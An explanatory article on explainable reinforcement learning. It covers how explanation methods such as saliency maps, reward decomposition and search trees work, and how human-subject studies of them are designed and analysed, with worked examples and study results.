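# Evaluating explanations of machine learning decisions made over sequences of actions

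## Sequential decisions and the explanations given for them

Some machine learning systems make a single decision, as when a classifier labels a photograph. Others, such as game-playing programs, robots and traffic-light controllers, make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which they make the next. Research on explaining these systems, much of it called explainable reinforcement learning, tries to show people why a system acted as it did, using pictures, numbers or words.

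The practical purpose of an explanation is to help people decide when to rely on the system. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, give the example of a test pilot who must work out when a human should override the decisions of an AI-powered aircraft. An overall success rate does not help the pilot much. The pilot needs a *mental model*, a personal understanding of how the system works that is good enough to predict what it will do, and the explanation is supposed to improve that model. Researchers have to test whether it does by studying people, and understanding those tests requires some basic vocabulary.

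### States, actions and values

An *agent* is a machine learning system that chooses actions one after another in an environment. At each step it receives a *state*, which describes its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. A policy can assign one action to each state or spread probability over several. *Reinforcement learning* uses the rewards to train an agent to maximise their total over time.

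That total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

Take a grid of one row and five cells. Cell 1 holds a small chest worth 4, the agent starts in cell 2, cell 3 is empty, cell 4 is mud and costs 2 to enter, and cell 5 holds a large chest worth 10. Opening either chest ends the episode. The agent can move west or east, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going west from the start earns 4 at once. Going east earns nothing on the first move, −2 on the second and 10 on the third, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3. The same sum for the other cells, with the agent acting as well as it can after the first move, gives:

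| Cell | Q(west) | Q(east) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 4 | 6.3 |
| 3 (empty) | 5.67 | 7 |
| 4 (mud) | 6.3 | 10 |

East is the better action everywhere, although its immediate reward from the start is lower. The ranking also depends on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.6, going east from the start is worth only 2.4, so the agent should take the small chest.

An agent has to learn these values from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a common method:

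$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose all values start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks east to the large chest. After the first walk, the value of east from the mud is 5, while the value of east from cell 3 is −1, because its update has so far included only the penalty for entering the mud. The second walk raises the value from cell 3 to 0.75. The value of east from the start rises above zero only on the third walk. Estimates for rarely visited states can therefore stay wrong for a long time. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table, and nobody can read the values off cell by cell.

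### Agents that look ahead and agents that do not

A *model-free* agent of this type assigns a value to each action and takes the action with the highest value. It does not predict what comes next. In the grid, it stores the value 6.3 but no information about mud. A *model-based* agent has a learned or supplied model of the environment that predicts the state following each action, and it can search through those predictions before it moves.

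Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe a model-based agent that matters for much of the evidence on fault-finding. It plays Tug of War, a two-player game that their laboratory built on the StarCraft II engine. Each player buys buildings that produce troops in one of two lanes, and the troops march on the opponent's bases. The agent chooses its purchases at a *decision point* before each 30-second wave. A learned ranker proposes the agent's 20 most promising purchases and the opponent's 10. A learned transition model predicts the state that would follow each pairing. The search then repeats from each predicted state with 5 purchases and 3 replies, giving 3,000 possible futures one minute ahead. A value function estimates the chance of winning from each, and the agent picks the purchase with the best outcome, assuming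 the opponent makes its best reply.

The two types are less distinct than their names suggest. Lam and colleagues took both the ranker and the value function from a Q-function trained by model-free methods. The agent searches two waves ahead, and beyond that it relies on a value estimate as opaque as any model-free agent's.

### What each kind of explanation shows

Some explanations address a single action, some a particular sequence of actions, and some the whole policy. They also differ in what they require from the agent, which limits where they can be used.

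A **saliency map** marks the parts of an input image that most influenced an action. Some methods compute it by disturbing the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred a small patch of the game screen, ran the altered image through the agent's network, and took half the squared change in the network's raw action scores as the patch's importance. They repeated this across the screen, at every fifth pixel to save time, to produce a heat map. Other methods trace gradients back through the network or take the map from a built-in attention layer.

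Such maps changed the researchers' explanation of how their Pong agent won. The agent beat the game's scripted opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers supposed that it lured the opponent low and then aimed high. The maps showed that, as the agent lined up the shot, its output depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable.

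But a saliency map shows locations without reasons, and people tend to supply the reasons themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had supported with saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for three. They then tested some claims by altering the games. In Breakout, agents seem to aim the ball at a gap in the brick wall, and the gap was bright on the map. When the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness did not reliably move with them. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score in four ways. The points the agent earned changed by different amounts, but the saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern over time. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses. The account of the Pong shot is a plausible hypothesis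 of this kind, and it could be tested by altering the opponent.

**Reward decomposition** splits an action's expected reward into its separate sources. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is already a sum of meaningful types $c$, so that the action value is a sum too:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The types in the grid are large chest, small chest and mud. From the start, east is worth 8.1 + 0 − 1.8 = 6.3 and west is worth 0 + 4 + 0 = 4. Subtracting west's value from east's for each type gives the reasons for preferring east: +8.1 for the large chest, −4 for the small chest forgone and −1.8 for the mud, a net advantage of 2.3. These differences are usually shown in a bar chart. When there are many types, Juozapaitis and colleagues cut the list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total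 of the disadvantages. Here the large chest is enough, since its advantage of 8.1 exceeds the total disadvantage of 5.8.

The bars do not show when a reward will arrive or by what route. The parts they show may also be wrong, depending on how the components are trained. The earlier Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) trains each component as if it alone controlled the agent. In the grid, the small-chest component would value a move east at 3.24, as if the agent then turned back for the small chest. The large-chest component would still be 8.1, and the mud component would be 0, as if the agent stayed out of the mud. The total would be 11.34 for an action worth 6.3. Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this problem in their own grid world, where an HRA agent one step from a treasure kept walking into a wall because its gold component still included the value of gold elsewhere. They instead updated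 every component on the assumption that the agent takes the action with the highest total value, and they proved that this converges to the correct parts when the values are stored in a table.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a later user study, used HRA for its explanations. It reports that, in a highway-driving environment, the agent learned about as well as one trained on the undivided reward. According to Juozapaitis and colleagues, however, an HRA agent can perform well while its component values misdescribe its policy, so this check does not show whether the reward bars in the explanations are accurate.

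A **policy summary** is a short selection of moments from an agent's behaviour, meant to show its overall strategy. It usually consists of video clips or still states that an algorithm selects by importance, often measured as the gap between the values of the available actions. An assessor (the person who judges the agent) can see in a few minutes what would otherwise take hours of watching. The summary does not explain why the agent acted as it did, and the assessor does not see any behaviour that the algorithm leaves out.

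A **counterfactual** explains why an agent chose one action over another by describing an alternative. One version alters the state until the agent's choice changes. If the grid agent's state included the chests' contents, the explanation might be that the agent would have gone west if the small chest had been worth 7 points. Another version keeps the state, changes the action and follows the consequences. Going west would earn 4 points and end the episode, whereas the agent's chosen route crosses mud and then earns 10 points. Both versions depend on the quality of the generated alternative. Saulières reproduces a case from Ms. Pac-Man in which a generative network, used to create a similar screen on which the agent would move left, produced one with no Ms. Pac-Man in it.

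A **search-tree explanation** is a diagram of the actions an agent considered and the future states it predicted for each, so it requires a model-based agent. Lam and colleagues' interface for the game Tug of War first shows the line of play the agent rated best, and the user can then expand alternatives. It shows each predicted state as a small picture of the board and labels each action with the agent's estimate of how the game will end. A person can check the intermediate steps against the rules. In one game, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health by the next wave, which the rules do not allow.

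The tree is the closest of these forms to the computation that produced the decision, but it is large. It also contains the agent's simplifications. The Tug of War agent receives troop positions in eight coarse map sections, without any individual soldier's health, and its model predicts only one outcome for fights that involve chance. People could read this tree because its states already meant something to them. Lam and colleagues warn that if an agent searched over internal codes it created itself, there would be little to show in a drawing of the tree.

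A **plain-language account** states the reason for an action in a sentence. Some systems fill a template with quantities from the agent's own model, such as the probability of reaching a goal, and the sentence is then as accurate as those quantities. Others train a second model on explanations that people wrote for recorded actions. This produces more natural prose, but the second model is trained to write what a person would say about the action, and nothing in that training ties the sentence to the agent's computation. Agents built on language models write out reasoning as they work, and that text also may not reflect how the agent chose its actions.

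There is little evidence on which of these to prefer. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières reviewed, 55 compared their explanations with another method's. People may also understand an explanation without being able to act on it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier review, concluded that explanations based on reward may help laypeople see how objectives shape behaviour, but need further steps before anyone can act on them.

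### Why a sequence is harder to judge than a classification

Many of these techniques were first developed for classifiers. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI conference of January 2026, that this origin has held the field back. They define sequential decision-making as a series of related choices over time, made in pursuit of a goal or a total reward, in which earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states may influence each choice. A map of influential features can show what triggered one action, but not how the action serves the long-term aim or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

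Baier and colleagues want planning, reinforcement learning and robotics to treat explanation as one shared problem. They observe that none of the explanation methods they reviewed is limited in principle to the subfield that produced it, yet useful ideas have not spread between subfields. For instance, planning researchers have methods for finding and correcting differences between a user's understanding of the task and the agent's, but reinforcement learning researchers have barely used them. Some techniques do depend on how the agent works, since a search tree cannot help explain an agent that does not search. Still, assessors face the same difficulties in all three fields, and these are a stronger reason to treat explanation as a common class of problem than the portability of any one technique.

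The most obvious difficulty is delay. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label immediately, but in Tug of War the only reward comes at the end of a game that may last 40 waves, and a loss does not show which purchase caused it. When Lam and colleagues looked for errors in lost games, they learned little from the early decision points because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning, since a strong agent can recover from a poor opening.

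There may also be no correct action to compare with. Khanna and colleagues point out that several responses can lead to a good outcome, and that the person on the spot may be the only one who knows the circumstances. They therefore define a *failure* as a visible decision that is inadequate by the individual user's standards, even if the agent later recovers. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether a failure occurred, which makes it hard to score their judgements simply as right or wrong.

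A good action can come from bad reasoning, too. Khanna and colleagues use the software engineering term *fault*, or bug, for erroneous reasoning that can cause a failure. For example, if the grid agent's model assigns no penalty to the mud, the agent values going east at 8.1 instead of the true 6.3, but east is still the right choice. If the small chest held 7, the same agent would still go east, and would now be wrong. An assessor who grades only actions would pass this agent until the chest changed. Catching the fault earlier requires an explanation that shows the predicted penalty for the mud. Khanna and colleagues accordingly define locating a fault as finding the part of the explanation that reveals the error. Any such test cannot detect faults in reasoning that the explanation omits.

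The last difficulty is that there is too much for anyone to review in full. Baier and colleagues note that even a simple plan, a fixed list of actions, can run to hundreds or thousands of steps. A full game of Tug of War has up to 40 decision points, each with its own tree of 3,000 futures. Lam's group of five, all developers or designers of the system, spent about four hours on 13 lost games and chose where to look largely by intuition. They went to moments just before the estimated chance of winning dropped, or where the estimates varied sharply from one action to the next.

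## How human studies of these explanations are designed

Nobody can review an agent's full record, so researchers test an explanation by having people do a small part of the assessor's job that can be scored. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the task resembles the real job, what the comparison group saw, which decision points were included and who took part.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

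*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation by how closely each matches real-world use.

In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the system's intended users do the task it is meant for, or a shortened version of it. For the AI-powered aircraft, test pilots would decide when to override the controls, and researchers would count the errors the pilots caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how well people do the same task when another person supplies the explanation, which is a demanding standard of comparison.

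A *human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task so that people without expertise, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, can do it. Participants might predict a system's output from its input and an explanation, or work out what change would alter the output. They might also pick the better of two explanations, though this measures preference and has no correct answer. Studies in which students or paid volunteers judge a game-playing agent are human-grounded. Applying their results to pilots assumes that the simplified task kept the factors that make the real one hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to choose which factors to keep as an open problem.

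A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common procedure for agents, in which researchers remove the states or input features that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall is evidence of *fidelity*, meaning that the explanation matches what drives the agent. Removing unmarked states or features should make little difference.

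A human study can fail to reveal that an explanation is unfaithful to the agent's reasoning. Inaccurate reward bars could mislead every participant about why an agent prefers an action and still help them guess the action, because the bars' total is still highest for the action the agent chooses. But a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to almost anyone, as a printout of every weight in the agent's network would be. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend tests without people mainly for types of explanation that human studies have already validated, for methods at an early stage, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

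### Tasks with a checkable answer

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) classify the tasks that researchers can set. They want to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do. They separate two uses of explanations, debugging and teamwork. In debugging, a developer checks an agent before release or investigates a fault afterwards. In teamwork, a person works alongside the agent or supervises it.

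| Measure | Question | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debugging** | | | |
| Next action | What will the agent do next, or over the next few steps? | The policy's own choice | Can be easy to guess; reveals little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Which goal on this list is the agent pursuing? | The reward function used in training | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
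| Sub-goal | What is the agent trying to do over the next handful of actions? | The researchers' own label | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual policy | What change to the state would make the agent act differently? | The policy's choice in the altered state | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Time taken | How long does a person need to answer? | Clock time | Very noisy |
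| **Teamwork** | | | |
| Task completion | How well does the team do the task? | Score or reward | The team may do well without an explanation |
| Inter-agent conflict | How often do teammates get in each other's way? | Count of blocked moves, duplicated work and failed communication | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | How long does the team or person need? | Clock time | Noisy, and not always related to effectiveness |

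Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the debugging measures with a soldier agent in a small grid world, where skeletons threaten a farming villager. A participant might have to predict that the soldier will move north, that its goal is to protect the villager, or that its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge. For the counterfactual question, the participant might have to recognise that the soldier would be free to attack if the villager were three tiles closer.

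Some of these answers are more certain than others. The policy determines what the agent does next, but the reward function is a less certain guide to what the agent has learned to pursue. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents on four different goals in the game Ms. Pacman and noticed that the agents sometimes acted in ways that served their goal poorly. The only answer available for sub-goals is the researchers' annotation, so a participant who disagrees with it may be right.

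None of the debugging measures requires people to look for an error, and a person could predict a flawed agent's behavior perfectly without noticing the flaw. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) came closer to a fault investigation. Its 70 participants, 37 with explanations and 33 without, had to identify what in an agent's surroundings had led it to act unexpectedly.

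Papers in this field define "objective" and "subjective" measures differently. Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do, and subjective if it records what they report about themselves. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes any assessment from human feedback as subjective and uses "objective" only for quantities such as the agent's total reward and the explanation's fidelity, so an evaluation it calls objective may not have involved any people.

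### What the comparison group sees

A participant who predicts well with an explanation might have predicted just as well without one. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation condition in every study, partly because it reveals questions that people answer at random or with a consistent bias.

Studies can set up a comparison group in several ways. If the group sees only the current state, its score reflects the rules of the game and people's assumptions about agents. If it watches the agent play, the difference between the groups' scores measures what the explanation adds to watching. This comparison is usually more practical because most users can watch the agent. If the group receives a rival explanation, the study can show which explanation works better, but not whether either is better than none.

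Participants who receive explanations also receive extra time and attention. In the study for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants watched three game-playing agents in 12 video sequences, with or without explanations. The explanation group had about 15 minutes of additional training, with many examples and a chance to ask questions. Any advantage for that group could come partly from the training. Giving the comparison group an equally long session on the game would remove this doubt.

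Comparing an explanation with a rival one controls for attention if the rival is credible. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared its method with a heat map of the highest value the agent assigned to each location, and with the average expected reward of two alternative paths. Many studies use weaker rivals. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons with explanations that were clearly worse, for example because they contained grammatical errors or logical flaws.

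If a study compares two conditions, its statistical analysis must also test the difference between them. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), participants read four prompts with a language model's responses and picked which of four descriptions fitted the trend in them. An algorithm chose the examples for half of the judgements, and the other half used a random draw. The researchers tested accuracy against the 25% expected from guessing, which can show that people do better than guessing but not that the algorithm's examples helped them more than random ones.

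Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one version of an explanation or all of them. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared charts with animated images by showing each participant both, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. But people carry over what they learn from one version to the next. Towers and colleagues randomised the order of their explanations, which spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it.

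### Which decisions people judge, and what the explanation gives away

The choice of decision points can make a test trivial. When the grid agent is in the mud, the large chest is one step to the east, and almost anyone would predict that the agent takes it. At the start, both directions are plausible, and a reliable prediction requires some idea of how the agent weighs a distant reward against a near one. Yet the gap between action values, a common measure of importance, is 3.7 in the mud and 2.3 at the start, so a researcher who samples the most "important" decision points would pick the easier question.

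If most moves in ordinary play are routine, participants would also score well on a random sample by trusting the agent everywhere. Sampling only failures would let them score well by distrusting it everywhere.

What a study can show also depends on how closely its test resembles the examples that people have already seen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched an agent play, read explanations and then made eight predictions. In four of these, the agent's behaviour followed from a chain of causes that had come up in training, but with different numbers. Success on those four shows that people can reapply an explanation, but not that they can anticipate the agent in a new kind of situation. The number of situations also matters. Towers and colleagues drew their questions from 20 game screens. More participants would have made the results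 for those screens more precise, but would not have made the screens more representative.

An explanation may also contain the answer to the question participants are asked. If researchers show the grid agent's total action values and then ask for its next move, participants only have to pick the larger number, so a high score shows only that they can compare the values. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a next-action test rules out explanations that state the action, and that a goal test limits how much an explanation can reveal about the goal. Sub-goal questions avoid both problems. Counterfactual explanations often present the change that a counterfactual question asks for. An explanation can also give away the answers to only some questions. In the Ms. Pacman study, only one of the four goals involved negative rewards, so a minus sign in the display of expected rewards revealed that goal.

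One remedy is to explain some decision points and test people on others with no explanation in view. This measures the mental model they have retained, but it may underestimate the benefit to an assessor who could consult the explanation while working. The right choice depends on how people will use the explanation in practice.

### Who takes part, and how hard the task is

Suh and colleagues found that many human studies of explainable AI recruited college students even though the intended users were experts such as pilots or doctors. Some studies had only two or three domain experts, and 13 of 128 did not report how many people took part. Many papers also did not report the participants' relationship to the authors, which matters because colleagues may have reasons to give favorable ratings.

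Studies with non-experts can still answer some questions well. To test *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining whether an agent is acting safely, researchers recruited 270 students and online workers across nine conditions. They paid each participant $1.50 plus 10 cents per correct answer to encourage effort. They also chose a simple navigation task so that participants could focus on safety instead of learning the environment. This design works well for testing whether people can understand the explanations, but it provides weaker evidence about experts who know the environment well and bear the consequences of a mistake.

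Studies with small samples can reliably detect only large effects. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of 38 people, mostly experienced gamers, split into control, text and audio groups. For its first hypothesis, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, which would mean that the average person in the better group outscored about four-fifths of the other group. The study would often miss a smaller benefit that could still be worth having, so the researchers call their work exploratory. Even smaller samples are common in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which listed the sample size as a limitation.

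A task that is too hard or too easy can hide an explanation's effect, however large the sample. People who guess among four options get about 25% right. If both groups score at that level (a floor effect), the explanation may be useless, the question may be unanswerable, or the instructions may be unclear. In the Ms. Pacman study, accuracy was close to 25% with two of the four explanations, and several participants wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's comparison with human-produced explanations would help identify the cause. If people still guess after an expert has explained the agent to them, the task is probably at fault. If the comparison group already gets 95% right, an explanation can add at most five percentage points. A short pilot study would reveal either problem.

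Scoring can also hide differences that matter for reliance. In the *Causal Lens* study, a correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none. A participant who answered "I don't know" eight times would score 8 out of 16. So would a participant who made four correct and four wrong predictions, but only that participant would have acted on false beliefs about the agent.

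### Repeated answers from one person

Most of these studies collect several answers from each participant. Someone who has misread the explanation will probably get most questions wrong, and someone who knows the game well will get most of them right. A second answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from somebody new.

The *intraclass correlation* $r$ expresses how much. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. At 0, one person's answers are no more alike than answers from strangers, and at 1 they are all the same. If each person gives $m$ answers, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor known as the design effect:

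$$1 + (m-1)r$$

If 100 people give 4 answers each, as they did for each explanation in the Ms. Pacman study, and $r$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The 400 answers then carry as much information as 400 / 1.3, or about 308, independent ones. If 29.5% of the answers were correct, this would be significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing in a two-sided test at the 5% level with 400 independent answers, but not with 308.

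The loss grows with the number of answers per person. The study of language-model objectives collected 400 judgements from 20 people, an average of 20 each. With the same $r$, the design effect would be 2.9, and the 400 judgements would be worth about 138 independent ones. The study's binomial test assumes that all the judgements are independent. However many questions each person answers, they can contribute at most $1/r$ independent answers, or ten if $r$ is 0.1. Twenty people could therefore contribute at most 200, so recruiting more people would help more than adding questions. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and researchers have to estimate $r$ from their own data.

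The formula applies to an average score and to comparisons between separate groups. When the same people try two explanations, the correlation between each person's scores can help, because subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that person's general ability.

Answers can also cluster by session or decision point. In the 2021 video study, participants attended in groups of up to four, all in the same condition, so one person's question during training could influence the others. A confusing game screen can lead everyone who sees it to the same wrong answer. Researchers can calculate one score per person before comparing groups, or use a statistical model that estimates separate effects for people, sessions and decision points.

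### How often researchers test people, and what they measure

Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers found) had tested their explanations on people.

This figure probably greatly underestimates how often researchers test new explanation methods. The search missed any paper that ran a user study but didn't mention it in one of the expected phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. The Scopus search covered a much broader range of papers, which may explain part of the gap.

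Counts for reinforcement learning are closer to Nauta's. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers, leaving eight (32%) with some. The 2022 review *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24%). Its later, expanded version by Milani and colleagues found them in 16 of 74 (22%), according to Towers and colleagues. Saulières also found that a relatively small proportion of papers included a user study. These reviews overlap, since Saulières drew on the earlier ones, but they suggest that between a fifth and a third of papers include user studies.

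Many human studies measure opinions. Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers in the field prefer to measure fidelity and the agent's performance, and that those who involve people commonly ask them to rate the explanations. In explainable AI more broadly, Suh and colleagues found papers whose only evaluation was a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that most measured trust with questionnaires, usually on five- or seven-point scales. Many instead counted how often people agreed with the system, but people can agree even when it is wrong. In healthcare, most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, which makes scores hard to compare between studies.

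Studies of reinforcement learning agents often combine ratings with a scored task. Participants in the *Experiential Explanations* study made predictions and then rated the explanations for satisfaction, completeness, trust and four other qualities. The world-model study had separate hypotheses about finding causes of failure, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. With four independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so researchers need to name the main outcome in advance. If the explanations are meant to help people judge an agent, that outcome should be the scored task. Researchers can then use the ratings to check whether the people who feel they understand the agent are the ones who can predict it.

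## Predicting the agent's next action

In the simplest scored task, people predict what the agent will do next. This is a realistic part of the test pilot's job, because a pilot who can anticipate the aircraft's actions has time to overrule it.

In a prediction test, the participant watches the agent act and studies explanations of its actions. The experimenter then shows a new state without revealing the agent's choice, and the participant predicts what the agent will do. The experimenter scores the prediction against the action the agent takes. A comparison group does the same task without explanations.

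Studies differ in ways that affect participants' scores. Some let participants name any available action, while others offer a short list, which makes a correct guess more likely. Some finish the teaching before the test begins, while others reveal and explain each action right after the prediction, so participants can learn during the test. In either design, the explanation of a decision must stay hidden until the participant has answered.

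### Predicting an agent and describing it

A person may be able to predict what an agent will do without being able to explain how it works. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) measured both abilities in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small strategy game, later named 4-Towers, in which the agent controls a tank at the centre of a map. Each of the map's four quadrants holds a friendly or hostile object, such as a fort or a city, and the tank must attack one of these objects at every decision point. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

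The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, but 97 had at least ten hours of experience with real-time strategy games. One group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars for each possible action, and a fourth saw both additions. The bars split the agent's expected score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

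All participants predicted the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they studied the map, wrote down which object they expected the agent to attack and why, and then saw the attack along with their group's explanation. They could therefore use only the explanations of earlier decisions when making each prediction. After the last decision, participants explained in writing how the agent chose its actions. The researchers scored these answers against a list of four basic concepts, each worth 25%, with small bonuses for extra insights and small deductions for errors.

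People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher on the written account than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning a gap this large would arise about once in 200 studies if the explanations made no difference). The reported statistics imply a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over none, but with about 31 people per arm, the study could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, with everyone who did not. Those who saw the bars scored significantly higher (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the people who saw both explanations, so they do not show that either one works by itself.

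In every arm, the share of people who correctly predicted the agent's next action varied markedly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any arm improved over the session. Everyone saw the decisions in the same order, and the later ones may have been harder, which could have hidden some learning. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues looked back on the study and concluded that reward bars had helped prediction more than saliency maps, though inconsistently.

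*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the experiment. It reports that the people who saw both explanations, whose written accounts were the best, predicted worse in some situations than those in any other arm. They also reported disproportionately high mental load on a standard questionnaire.

The marking scheme may explain part of this mismatch. It gave a quarter of the marks for recognising that the agent was trying to maximise its score, and the reward bars showed predicted scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars. Some of those 36 may have been describing the display more than the agent.

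But the bars also showed that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. This expectation was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. Anderson and colleagues traced the "paranoia" to the training method, which had the agent learn its values while it was still trying random moves. All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen reward bars. Someone without the bars could have predicted every attack correctly and still had little chance of noticing it.

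### Explanations that teach how the game works

Prashan Madumal and colleagues found a clearer benefit for prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They used a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and drew a graph of what causes what in the game. For example, barracks make it possible to train marines, and more marines can destroy more enemy units. A statistical model estimated the size of each effect while the agent trained. The system could answer "why" and "why not" questions by following the graph from an action to the agent's goal. If asked why the agent had not built barracks, it might answer that supply depots were more desirable at that moment because they would help destroy more enemy units and buildings.

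The researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them equally among four groups. One group watched gameplay without explanations. Another received "relevant variable" explanations, which stated what an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one group in a standard version and the other in a more detailed version. Participants first watched five clips, and those with explanations could ask as many questions as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new ten-second clips and predicted the agent's next action from a short list.

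Participants given the standard causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16 points, compared with 10.20 for the detailed version, 8.97 for relevant variables and 8.53 for gameplay alone. The standard version significantly outperformed both gameplay alone (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not significantly outperform either.

Participants earned one point for answering "I don't know", but this hardly affected these results. When Madumal and colleagues scored that answer as zero, no average fell by more than 0.1, so participants must rarely have chosen it. Under that scoring, people given standard causal explanations predicted about 68% of actions correctly, compared with about 53% for people who only watched gameplay. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine causes from different examples than when they could reuse a causal chain they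 had already seen.

People given causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better, but they did not trust the agent significantly more or rate their own understanding significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

It is less clear what the successful participants had learned. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the causal model describes the environment, not the agent's policy. Its explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. Participants may have become better at the game and then predicted the agent's actions by asking what a sensible player would do. Those predictions would have been wrong if the agent had learned to play badly, for example by building barracks at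 the wrong time.

The follow-up fitted a small decision tree to the agent's recorded actions, to bring the explanations closer to the agent's own choices. It also added the "distal" action, a later action that the current one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations of agent behaviour written by 30 people, who often mentioned what the agent would do later. A distal explanation might be that the agent is training marines because it has fewer than the best number and needs them in order to attack.

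In the main experiment, 90 people each worked through three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. They answered four questions per scenario, and each percentage below is based on 120 answers from 30 people.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

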